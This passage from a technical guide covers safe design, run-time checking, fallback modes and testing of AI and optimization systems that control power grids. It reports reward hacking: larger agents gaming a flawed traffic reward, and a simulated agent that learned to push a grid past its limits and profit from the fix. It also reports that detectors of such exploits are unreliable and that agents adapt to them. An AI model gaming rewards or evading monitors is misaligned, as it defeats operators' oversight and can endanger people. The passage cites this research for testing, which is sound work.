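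Operators usually disconnect whole circuits, so a constraint that protects one patient's home may also protect hundreds of neighbours and shift the cuts to other consumers. Giving the patient a backup battery can be better. If the device needs 0.3 kW and the longest planned cut is four hours, the battery has to deliver 1.2 kWh, plus a margin for delays. Hospitals and other critical sites need protection arranged in advance.

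Legal duties rarely determine which formula to use. Matt and colleagues note that network companies often have to give customers non-discriminatory access, and that some laws also tell them to minimize the curtailment of renewable energy. Several rows of the solar table are compatible with the first duty, but all of them can conflict with the second. Some requirements are more specific. According to Chen and Xu, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric requires at least 60% of participants in one virtual power plant program to come from disadvantaged or low-income communities. That rule governs who takes part, so a designer would still need to check which participants are called on and paid.

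### Choosing a weight, a constraint or a payment

Weights in the objective are suited to differences in harm that the operator is willing to trade against cost. For load shedding, the most useful weight penalizes cutting power to consumers who have been cut before, because it rotates the burden without requiring a forecast of future shortages. Weights that protect vulnerable groups need more care, because the cuts those groups avoid shift to the group with the next-lower priority.

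A constraint is better for protection that shouldn't depend on price, such as a maximum number of hours without power. Like most grid limits, it should be soft, because a damaged grid may have no solution that meets it. Caps on cuts also have to add up to at least the total cut, so three districts capped at 30 MWh each can't absorb 120 MWh.

To reduce discrimination, a designer can limit how closely the cuts follow chosen characteristics of each place, as *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) does. Such a limit, applied to income or ethnicity, would address a pattern like the one in Texas more directly than a Gini index, which doesn't account for who lives where.

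Paying consumers works best for voluntary cuts whose harm is temporary and easy to reverse, such as delaying a car's charging. Payment is a poor substitute for protection when people can't refuse the cut or a long outage could injure them. An operator can buy voluntary reductions first, rotate any remaining cuts by penalizing repeat outages on the same circuit, and cap the hours any circuit can go without power.

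## Deciding in advance how the system may fail

Rules for sharing outages work only if the optimizer is running, its data is correct and its instructions arrive. A designer can foresee most of the ways these conditions could fail, and decide for each one what the system must do, how fast, and who takes over. The table shows a sample plan for the two-plant grid, with a battery added and a learning agent in charge of dispatch.

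| Failure | What the system does | Time limit | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver finds no solution | Solves again with every limit soft; if that fails, starts plants in order of price | 1 minute | Dispatch operator |
| A reading is impossible or contradicts nearby meters | Replaces it with an estimate and leaves a wider margin on the affected lines | 10 seconds | Engineer on duty, who confirms the reading |
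| The battery stops receiving commands | Holds its last setting briefly, then responds to the local frequency | 1 minute | The battery's own controller |
| The run-time check rejects an action | Sends the nearest safe action or, if there is none, the conventional program's schedule | 1 second | Conventional dispatch program |
| Supply falls short | Calls on voluntary reductions, then rotates outages | 10 minutes | Dispatch operator and local utilities |

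The time limits are examples. Real ones must leave enough time to detect the failure, decide what to do and do it before damage occurs. Suppose an overloaded line can last 15 minutes. If the operator needs five minutes to notice and five to decide, and plant B needs ten to raise its output, the overload lasts 20 minutes. The operator is too slow to be the fallback for this failure, so an automatic response has to start within five minutes.

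### Checking an action before it reaches the grid

The simplest run-time check works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The check simulates the action on a model of the grid and calculates the resulting flows, voltages or frequency.
3. It compares the results with the limits.
4. It sends the action on if every limit holds. Otherwise it blocks the action and sends a fallback instead.

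Suppose demand on the two-plant grid rises from 90 to 100 MW while A produces 70 MW and B produces 20 MW. The agent proposes to raise A to 80 MW. The check predicts an overload on the 70 MW line and blocks the action. If the fallback is to keep the old schedule, the line is safe but the consumers are 10 MW short.

A better check moves the proposal to the nearest safe action:

minimize Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² subject to Σ pᵢ = D and every other limit,

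where p̂ᵢ is the output that the agent proposed for plant i. Here the answer is 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B, which also meets demand. But the check tests only safety, so it would pass a wasteful schedule of 40 MW from A and 60 MW from B unchanged.

A control barrier function limits how fast the grid may approach a limit. Let h be the remaining safety margin, which is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. The check allows an action only if

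dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. For example, suppose a battery must always keep 2 MWh for emergencies. With E megawatt-hours stored, the margin is E − 2, and discharging at u megawatts shrinks it by u megawatt-hours an hour. The condition becomes u ≤ α·(E − 2). If α is 0.5 per hour, the battery may discharge at 4 MW when it holds 10 MWh, at 1 MW when it holds 4 MWh, and not at all at 2 MWh.

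The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, the check runs often enough, and some available action meets the condition.

### When no available action is safe

The last of those requirements can fail after a sudden fault. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that simulated each proposed action one step ahead on a 14-bus grid and blocked it if any line would exceed 98% of its capacity. In the stress test, which was also simulated, Malik took a line out of service in each of 20 episodes of up to 200 steps.

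| | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 121% | – |
| Agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the agent's survival time, but lines still reached 114% of their capacity. Blocking a bad action doesn't remove an existing overload. According to the paper's implementation notes, the agents could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and when the shield blocked an action, the agent did nothing, although the main text describes a search for the nearest safe action. The two-level agent, in which a learned policy sets goals for the grid's layout and a lower layer carries them out, did much better because it rarely proposed an action the shield had to block.

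The benefit was much smaller on a larger, 59-line grid that the agents had not seen in training. The simple agent survived all 200 steps there without a shield, and its peak loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the two-level agent with a barrier-style check. The shield helped most after a fault on a small grid, and these results provide little evidence that it helps on large ones.

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, built a check for cases where no action is safe. Their filter adjusts the commands of an existing controller by solving

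minimize ‖u − u₀‖² + κ·Σ ξⱼ²,

where u₀ is the controller's command, u the corrected one, ξⱼ the amount by which the correction misses barrier condition j, and κ the penalty for missing it. Because the barrier conditions are soft, the filter always returns a command.

On a test grid with four generators, the filter kept voltage and frequency within their limits after a 5% rise in demand. Without it, the voltage went outside its limits. The filter could not fully correct larger disturbances on a 39-bus grid. When demand rose by 15% in one second, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of 5.6 and raised the lowest voltage from about 0.84 to about 0.92 of the nominal value, still below the limit of 0.95. When demand rose by 20% over two seconds, the simulation collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter but ran for the full 3.8 seconds with it. In both tests, all ten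 of the filter's commands reached their limits.

Preventing a collapse is valuable even if the voltage leaves its normal range, but it is weaker than guaranteeing safety. Albustami and colleagues could certify safety in advance only for mild cases, with a 2% rise in demand and a 1% forecast error. In the hardest test, the filter's calculations took 15 milliseconds on average, within the 20 milliseconds available, but up to 87. On a 140-bus grid, the preparatory calculations did not finish in a practical time.

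The best protection is to avoid states with no safe action. Tabas and Zhang did this by keeping their agent in a region where a safe next action always exists. If a fault could still push the grid out of that region, the designer has to specify which limits to give up first, as designers do when they set the penalties in a dispatch program.

### Wrong models and excessive caution

A check is only as good as its model of the grid. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, put two quick checks behind a learning agent that adjusts 48 generators on a 140-bus model of the grid in north-eastern North America. The first predicts line flows:

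new flows ≈ measured flows + H·Δp,

where Δp is the change in each plant's output and H contains the effect of one megawatt from each plant on each line. The second check treats all the generators as one large spinning machine and simulates the frequency for a second. It rejects an action if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz or change by more than 0.5 Hz a second. After a rejection by either check, conventional frequency control takes over.

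The flow formula is an approximation. Its worst error was 3.3 MW for a change of 300 MW, and Shamseldein recommends a margin of about 10 MW, which is only 1% of the capacity of a 1,000 MW line. The second check has a more serious gap. Its model has only one machine, so it would miss oscillations in which regions swing against each other.

An early version of the agent, which proposed total outputs instead of changes, had all its actions rejected. The final version had 0.78% of its actions rejected in the main test, but the rate depended heavily on the grid's inertia.

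| System inertia | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| 5.2 seconds (original grid) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| 3.1 seconds (main training grid) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 seconds | 11.5% |

Shamseldein attributes the rejections on the original grid to the agent proposing actions suited to the grid it was trained on. They don't mean that the original grid was more dangerous, because more inertia makes frequency easier to control. The conventional controller kept the grid stable, but the agent contributed almost nothing. An operator who monitored only the frequency would not have noticed this, so the system should raise an alarm when rejections become common.

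These tests are weak evidence about real emergencies. The simulator rebalanced supply and demand at every step, which kept the frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller was running. Shamseldein also tried removing each of 20 heavily loaded lines, but the power-flow calculation found no solution in 19 cases. Shamseldein attributes this to numerical difficulties with the test grid, but it leaves the checks almost untested against line failures.

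Even an accurate model can fail if its data is bad. If the agent and the check read the same faulty meter, both will approve an overload, so the check should have at least one independent measurement for each critical limit.

### What to fall back on

When a check rejects an action or a communication link fails, something simpler has to control the equipment. There are four common fallback modes.

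| Fallback mode | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | The interruption is short and conditions are steady | Demand, weather or stored energy is changing |
| Return to a schedule | The day is close to the forecast | A plant or line has failed since the operator made the schedule |
| Local automatic control | The device can measure the problem itself | The problem is elsewhere, such as on a distant line |
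| Human dispatch | The problem is unusual and develops slowly | The response has to come within seconds or involve thousands of devices |

Holding the last setting needs almost no extra software, but it is safe only for a time roughly equal to the spare capacity divided by the rate at which demand is rising. If the grid has 10 MW of reserve and demand is rising by 2 MW a minute, the plants can hold their settings for five minutes before consumers are short of power.

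A battery that holds its last instruction can make a shortage worse. Suppose a 10 MW battery is charging from the last of the day's solar power at 5:30 p.m. when its link fails. At 7 p.m. the operator expects it to supply 10 MW, but it is still drawing 10 MW, so the grid has 20 MW less than planned.

Holding a demand-response signal can also endanger people. In the earlier example of a home on a 40°C day, a two-hour event limits the air conditioner to 1.2 kW. If the link fails during the event and the thermostat keeps that limit, the home will slowly warm to 34°C. The thermostat should instead return to the household's settings after the event's scheduled end, with a random delay to spread out the rebound in demand.

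Local control needs no communication link. A battery can follow the rule

output = scheduled output + K·(60 − frequency).

With K at 20 MW per hertz, the battery supplies an extra 4 MW when the frequency falls to 59.8 Hz. This helps stop the fall, but the response can't adjust to conditions elsewhere in the network. If the battery is at plant A's end of a full line, the extra power will overload the line.

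Most equipment needs a sequence of fallback modes. The battery could hold its setting for a minute, then follow its stored schedule with the frequency rule on top, while an operator decides whether to send someone to the site.

A fallback also needs regular testing. During the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, 14 power-plant units tried to switch to a backup fuel. Three failed to switch, and nine others later had outages related to the backup fuel, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC and NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid. The reasons included leaks, a failed valve and never having run on the backup fuel before. In the Southwest Power Pool, 37 of 38 units switched successfully.

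### Disconnecting consumers, automatically and by hand

Load shedding is the last fallback in a supply shortage, and it can be automatic or manual. In automatic shedding, relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect circuits when it falls too low. Texas reserves at least 25% of demand for this, in three steps: 5% at 59.3 Hz, another 10% at 58.9 Hz and another 10% at 58.5 Hz. The relays act without a human decision, but they respond only to low frequency, and in the Iberian blackout similar automatic shedding made the excessive voltage worse.

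In the manual form, ERCOT orders a total cut and the transmission companies divide it in fixed proportions. For every 1,000 MW, Oncor has to cut 360 MW and CenterPoint 250 MW. Each company disconnects circuits from a prepared list and should then rotate the outage, restoring some circuits as it cuts others.

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, ERCOT had much less time than its plans assumed. Its rules allow 30 minutes to restore reserves, but once the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, operators had nine minutes before protective equipment would disconnect about 17,000 MW of power plants, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The frequency stayed below that level for more than four minutes. Automatic load shedding doesn't start until 59.3 Hz, so between the two levels only the operators' orders could stop the plants' timer.

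The manual cuts then became too large to rotate. They varied between 10,000 and 20,000 MW over 15 and 16 February, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Utilities could not freely use circuits reserved for automatic shedding or those serving hospitals and other critical loads. If s is the share of demand that a utility must cut, a the share reserved for automatic shedding and c the share on critical circuits, each remaining circuit is off for this fraction of the time:

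s / (1 − a − c).

The cuts ranged from 14% to 28% of ERCOT's peak demand. If a is 25% and c is, say, 30%, each remaining circuit is off 31% of the time during a 14% cut and 62% of the time during a 28% cut. If c were 47%, a 28% cut would use every remaining circuit, and the homes on them would have no power throughout the cut. Some utilities did use every remaining circuit, and some people had no power for up to four days.

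FERC and NERC recommend several ways to make it easier to rotate outages. Remote-controlled switches can divide a long circuit, so that a hospital keeps its power while the homes further along take turns losing theirs. Operators can use smart meters to find large sites that are using power they don't need, such as a closed factory. If a utility has to rotate circuits reserved for automatic shedding, it should start with the 58.5 Hz group, which the relays would disconnect last. Utilities also need to plan how they reconnect circuits, because heaters and motors all start at once after a long outage and can draw more than the circuit's normal peak.

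### Gas facilities that lost power in Texas

A critical load is protected only if the utility knows about it. The customer or a regulator has to identify the site, and the utility must then match the site's meter to a circuit and take that circuit off the list for outages. In Texas in 2021, this had not happened for most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed. One likely reason is that an application form for critical status excluded "field services", a term that usually covers gas producers.

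Cutting power to these sites reduced the fuel supply to power plants. Suppose an operator cuts 1,000 MW, including 20 MW for gas wells and processing equipment that supply fuel to 200 MW of power plants. Those plants stop, so the cut relieves the shortage by only 800 MW. Relieving it by 1,000 MW would take 1,250 MW of similar cuts. An optimizer that counts every megawatt of load shedding as a megawatt of relief would cut too little.

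ERCOT did not foresee the problem because it orders load shedding, but the utilities choose the circuits. Many utilities didn't know which circuits served critical gas sites.

At least one gas producer had also enrolled some of its facilities in an ERCOT demand-response program, describing them as sites with high electricity demand and low gas production. FERC and NERC concluded that other producers could have done the same, but they didn't establish how many had.

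Load shedding made the gas shortage worse but didn't start it. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70% below its January average. Across the storm area, freezing and other effects of the weather caused 58% of the decline and loss of power caused 23.5%. That 23.5% includes outages from storm-damaged power lines, which FERC and NERC could not separate from load shedding. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had them before load shedding began.

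Gas pipelines did better because all 32 that provided data had backup generators or batteries at their major facilities. That protection doesn't depend on a form or on how a utility rotates its outages.

Texas changed its rules within months. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, revised the form in March 2021 to cover production, processing and pipelines. Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June, requires officials to map the facilities that the electricity supply depends on and update the map every year. It also calls for at least one load-shedding drill each summer and winter, and has the utility commission examine whether companies followed their load-shedding plans.

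FERC and NERC recommended similar changes to the mandatory reliability standards, with proposals due before the winter of 2023–24. Under these changes, grid operators' emergency plans could not count on critical gas facilities for demand response, and utilities would have to identify those facilities and protect them from manual and automatic load shedding. Other gas facilities could still take part in demand response.

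The definition of "critical" has to be narrow, because each protected circuit lengthens the outages on the others. Under Senate Bill 3, a gas facility can qualify only if it is prepared to operate in a weather emergency. Without that requirement, a utility could keep supplying power to a frozen gas well while nearby homes go without heat.

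## Testing an objective before and after it is used

A failure plan covers only the failures its designer thought of. Tests can find others while a mistake still wastes only computer time. The five tests below are in order of increasing cost and risk, and an objective should pass each one before moving to the next.

### Score what the objective leaves out

An optimizer nearly always does well on the quantity it optimizes, so the designer learns little from a good score on it. The useful scores measure what the objective omits. In the two-plant grid with 75 MW of demand, switching off plant B lowers the hourly cost from $3,100 to $1,500 but also removes the consumers' voltage support, which only a separate voltage score shows.

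The inventory of grid services is the best source of such measures. A designer can add the longest outage on any one circuit, the rebound after a demand-response event and the share of payments that goes to the homes used most. Each measure needs a pass mark, such as "no worse than the program now in use", before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons to accept a bad result.

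A bad agent can also pass by luck. If a team trains 20 bad agents, each with a 5% chance of passing the voltage test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Keeping whichever agent passes makes the test part of the training, so the final test should use days that nobody used to choose between agents.

### Find where decisions flip

Most weights in an objective are estimates, so the second test changes them one at a time and records the values at which the decision changes. The table shows the results for four examples from earlier sections.

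| Weight | Value chosen | Flips at | What changes below that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the 70 MW line | $50/MW | $40/MW | The solver overloads the line |
| Value of lost load | $10,000/MWh | $8,000/MWh | The planner doesn't buy the reserve |
| Cost of an uncharged car | $10 | $7 | Charging starts at 3 a.m. instead of 2 a.m. |
| Discomfort weight on the 40°C day | $0.10 | $0.067 | The home gets hotter than 27°C |

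If a small change in an input would change the decision, the decision isn't necessarily a mistake, but someone should know about it. Survey estimates of the value of lost load differ by much more than 20%, so the operator can't rely on that number to settle whether to buy the reserve and has to make the decision openly.

Flip points change when prices change. If plant B's price rises from $60 to $75/MWh, each megawatt of overload saves $55, which is more than the $50 penalty, so the penalty no longer prevents the overload. The test should therefore vary prices as well as weights.

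Weights also interact. With ten weights and five settings for each, changing one at a time takes 50 runs, trying every pair takes 1,125, and trying every combination takes about 9.8 million. A fast solver can run all the pairs overnight. A learning agent has to be retrained for every setting, so its designer may have to test only the few weights that matter most.

### Replay past crises and invent new ones

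A replay is only as good as the simulator. One that leaves out voltage would pass any optimizer on the Iberian blackout.

| Crisis | What the simulator has to include | What a failing optimizer does |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2020 | Demand schedules that are too low, and financial offers with no plant behind them | Approves exports that the grid can't supply |
| Texas, February 2021 | Gas facilities that stop when their circuits lose power | Cuts too little demand, because some cuts also stop power plants |
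| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage, and plants that disconnect when it is too high | Runs too few plants that can absorb reactive power |

The simulator also has to recalculate what happens after each decision. A recording of the Spanish grid shows only the voltages that followed the operators' actions, and a different action at 12:10 would have produced different voltages at 12:30.

Tests should include invented crises, because past ones are few and designers have usually read about them. An invented crisis can combine past ones or prolong one, for example by adding two days to the Texas storm. It should also include bad measurements. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* tested a learned voltage controller by changing its readings of demand and renewable output by no more than 5%, choosing the changes that did the most harm. The resulting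 violations of the safe range were more than three times as large as under model-based control. Random errors of the same size would seldom produce such a harmful combination, so a test that uses only random noise can make a controller look safer than it is.

A designer can test an objective on invented behaviour as well as invented conditions. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that generates the behaviour a learned reward would score highest and has people judge it before any agent acts on the reward. In a simple navigation task, rewards learned in other ways wrongly scored continuing past the goal as good, while rewards learned with this method rarely scored an unsafe state as good. For a grid, the designer could compute the schedule that the reward scores highest and show it to an experienced operator.

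### How many simulated hours a rare event needs

Suppose blackouts happen at random, r times a year on average. The chance of seeing none in T years is

e^(−rT).

If blackouts occur independently at a constant average rate of one every ten years, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that they happen less often than that therefore requires about 30 years, or 262,800 hours, without a blackout.

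| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Overloads in fewer than 1% of dispatches | 299 dispatches |
| Blackouts less than once a year | 3 years (26,280 hours) |
| Blackouts less than once in 10 years | 30 years (262,800 hours) |
| Blackouts less than once in 100 years | 300 years (2.6 million hours) |

The 299 dispatches must come from different days, because 299 in a row at five-minute intervals cover only about 25 hours of weather and demand.

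Good systems would often fail a test that requires no blackouts in 30 simulated years. A system that averages one blackout in 20 years, half the allowed rate, would pass only 22% of the time. If the test instead simulated 195 years and allowed up to 12 blackouts, that system would pass about 81% of the time, while one that averages a blackout every ten years would still have less than a 5% chance of passing. The longer test requires 1.7 million simulated hours, or 20.5 million five-minute dispatches, which would take a single computer about eight months at one second per dispatch.

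Simulated years are less useful for testing when they repeat the same weather. If a planner builds 195 years from 20 years of weather records, a storm that comes once in 50 years may not appear in any of them.

Starting each simulation in the emergency reduces the simulated time needed. Suppose a severe cold spell comes once in ten years and lasts five days, and the target is a blackout less than once in 100 years. The system then has to avoid a blackout in at least nine cold spells out of ten. Running 29 simulated spells in a row without a blackout shows this with 95% confidence and takes 3,480 simulated hours instead of 2.6 million. But the result depends on the estimate of how often cold spells come, and it covers only blackouts that begin during one, unlike the Iberian blackout, which began at midday in late April.

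### Train an agent to attack the rules

People who replay crises look for failures they already understand, but a learning agent can search for unfamiliar ones. Wolgast, Veith and Nieße proposed this in *Towards reinforcement learning for vulnerability analysis in power-economic systems* (2021). In their simulated market for reactive power, an agent that controlled some of the demand learned to push the grid outside its limits and then profit by selling the remedy. This is evidence that a learning agent can discover such a scheme without human help, at least in a simulator. A follow-up, *ANALYSE* (2023), continued the work on agents that learn to attack energy systems.

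On the two-plant grid, the tester could let the attacking agent control plant C from the congestion example, with C's profit as its reward. With one market price for the whole grid, the agent should find the scheme that earns $350 an hour. With locational prices, it should find no profit. Running the attacker before and after a rule change shows whether the change removes the loophole or replaces it with another. A sensible pass mark is that the attacker earns nothing for a service it doesn't deliver.

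Another attacker can be rewarded for damage, such as the amount of demand that goes unserved. It should control only what an outsider could plausibly control, because an agent that can switch off every plant will succeed and testers will learn nothing from it.

If an agent searching for loopholes finds none, either the rules are sound or the agent is weak. To test the agent, the tester can add a known loophole to the simulation, such as a baseline that homes can inflate. If the agent misses it, its failure to find others is very little evidence that the rules are sound.

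### Run beside the operators, then with limited authority

In the fifth test, called shadow mode, the agent receives live data and proposes actions, but people or the existing program keep control. This exposes problems that don't appear in simulators, such as late measurements and mislabelled equipment, and operators can explain why they disagree with a proposal.

Shadow mode can also produce misleading scores, because the grid follows the operators' decisions and not the agent's. For example, if the agent proposes to empty a full 10 MWh battery at 5 p.m. and the operator keeps it full, the agent may propose to empty it again at 7 p.m. Counting both proposals would credit the agent with 20 MWh from a battery that holds 10. To prevent this, the test has to include a simulated battery that follows the agent's proposals.

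Shadow mode also provides little evidence about rare events. By the formula above, a year without a blackout shows only that blackouts would happen less than about three times a year.

Next, the agent gets limited authority. It might be allowed to move up to 5 MW between the two plants, in daylight hours, starting from the conventional program's schedule. The operator can calculate the worst result in advance. Moving 5 MW from A to B for no reason wastes $200 an hour, and moving it the other way overloads the line by at most 5 MW. The operator can raise the limit in steps, each with its own pass mark. If the agent misses the mark, the limit automatically returns to its previous level.

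### Why passing once is not enough

An objective that is safe with one agent can fail with a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of highway traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game, trained agents of different sizes on them, and measured the intended outcome separately. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents produced a worse outcome. In four of those five, the outcome dropped abruptly once the agents reached a certain size.

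One of the traffic rewards measured average speed, although the goal was a short journey for everyone. Small agents learned to merge a car from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the score, but the average journey became longer because traffic on the ramp was stuck.

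Testing the small agent would not have revealed this. In most of the nine cases the flawed reward was also positively correlated with the true outcome, so a designer who checked the correlation would have found it encouraging. The agents were small by today's standards, none ran a grid, and four of the flawed rewards did no harm. Still, the result is a strong reason to repeat the tests whenever a team upgrades its agent, even if the objective hasn't changed.

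Using a monitor to catch the change instead may be unreliable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma later got better results in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025). They combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and other small tasks. The detectors caught 81.7% of the exploits, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. In controlled tests, countermeasures reduced exploits by up to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. They found the trade-offs harder to manage in practice, because conditions drift, false alarms do harm and agents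 adapt to the detectors.

Those rates would be worse on a grid where exploits are rare. If one in five of the labelled episodes contained an exploit, the figures imply a false alarm in 5.6% of honest episodes. On a grid where only one in a hundred episodes contains an exploit, 13% of the same detectors' alarms would be correct. One of the detectors also compares the reward with the true objective, which must therefore be measured first, so a grid operator that has stopped scoring what the specified objective leaves out can't use it.

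New lines, new reserve products and large price changes are also reasons to test again. Shamseldein's dispatch agent ran well on the grid it was trained for, but nearly all its proposals were rejected when the grid's inertia was higher.

### Language models that write the objective

Some changes to an objective now begin as a typed request, such as "enforce N-1 security and raise demand at bus 7 by 10%", which a language model turns into code. In *ProOPF*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 121 such requests, prepared by four power-system experts. The table gives the best score any model reached on each type of request when the prompt included a few solved examples. The last column gives the better of two models' scores after the researchers added solver instructions, sample code and guidelines for turning descriptions into numbers.

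| Request | Example | Cases | Best score | With added guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the numbers, and gives them | Raise demand at one bus by 10% | 36 | 94% | – |
| Also adds a constraint or goal | Enforce N-1 security as well | 29 | 38% | – |
| Only implies the numbers | A heatwave makes lines sag | 30 | 7% | 27% |
| Implies the numbers and adds a constraint or goal | Choose which lines to switch off in a heatwave | 26 | 0% | 27% |

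The best model overall, Gemini 3.0 Pro, got 37% right. Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the test and probably make fewer mistakes, but even a high score may not be safe. With a model that is right 94% of the time, an operator who makes 20 simple changes a day gets about one wrong program a day. Training on examples also helped, raising a small open model's score from 0% to 33% on requests that only imply the numbers.

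GPT-5.2 often wrote a sound formulation in code that would not run, which an operator notices at once. A program that runs with the wrong limit is much more dangerous because the operator may not notice the error.

The benchmark's scoring can miss that kind of error because it counts an answer as correct when the optimal cost matches the expert's. At 60 MW of demand, the two-plant grid costs $1,200 an hour with or without the 70 MW line limit, so a model that omitted the limit would still pass. For each limit, a fair test needs at least one case in which that limit changes the optimal cost.

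*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the optimization problem, the system checks and patches it, and a conventional solver then computes the schedule. The check can catch a malformed problem, but not a well-formed one that contains the wrong number, such as 80 MW where the operator meant a different figure.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal that a model has misread an instruction. Tightening a limit never lowers the optimal cost, so if the cost falls after an operator asks for caution, the model has almost certainly made a mistake. Suppose an operator writes "heatwave, be careful with A's line", meaning that its rating should fall from 70 to 60 MW. At 100 MW of demand, the cost should rise from $3,200 to $3,600 an hour (60 × 20 + 40 × 60). If the model instead raises the rating to 80 MW to serve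 more air conditioners, the cost falls to $2,800.

A workable approval process treats every change to the objective like a change to safety-critical software:

1. The language model proposes a change to a fixed, tested base problem and never rewrites the whole problem. Shen and colleagues trained their model on changes of this kind, because rewriting everything invites errors.
2. A conventional program lists each changed number with its old value, new value and unit, and the operator confirms the list. A summary by the same language model isn't enough, since it could repeat its own misunderstanding.
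3. The system solves a standard set of cases with the old and new versions and shows which schedules changed.
4. A second person approves the change. The system stores it with the original request, the model's version, both names and the time.
5. Temporary changes expire by themselves, and one command restores the previous version.

In an emergency there may be no time for a second person to approve a change, so the operator can keep a short list of changes approved in advance, such as lowering a line's rating by up to 20% for an hour. Even a cautious change can do harm if it forces the solver to cut off consumers, so step 3 should still run. Raising a rating or lowering a penalty should always require the full process.

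### What regulators require

New York's order of 17 September 2026 required electric, gas and water utilities to file AI inventories within 60 days, by 16 November. They must also report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The regulators named hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among the risks, according to Utility Dive, and plan to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service as typical uses. The reported terms don't require utilities to publish an objective or pass any particular test, so the order is only a first step towards auditing objectives.

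NERC issues voluntary guidelines and mandatory standards for North America. The standard closest to version control is CIP-010, a cybersecurity rule. For the more important control systems, it requires companies to record a baseline configuration and to authorize and document changes to it. The baseline covers software, network ports and security patches. A new penalty factor may change none of those, so an operator can comply without recording who decided that reserves matter less than line limits.

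The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when companies use it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. An AI run-time check would probably qualify, but a program that only trades a battery's output probably wouldn't, and a dispatch agent is harder to classify. High-risk systems need risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply, so developers should confirm which date is in force.

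All of these rules depend on records that many companies may not have. According to an expert interviewed by Wilden, most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. This is one person's judgement, but a utility can easily test it on its own systems by having an engineer pick a past dispatch at random and try to reproduce it from the log. The log needs to contain the input data, the versions of the objective and the agent, the proposed action, the run-time check's result and the name of anyone who approved or overrode the action. For a language model, it also needs the full prompt and output, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next time. At one megabyte per five-minute dispatch, a year of these records takes up about 105 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.
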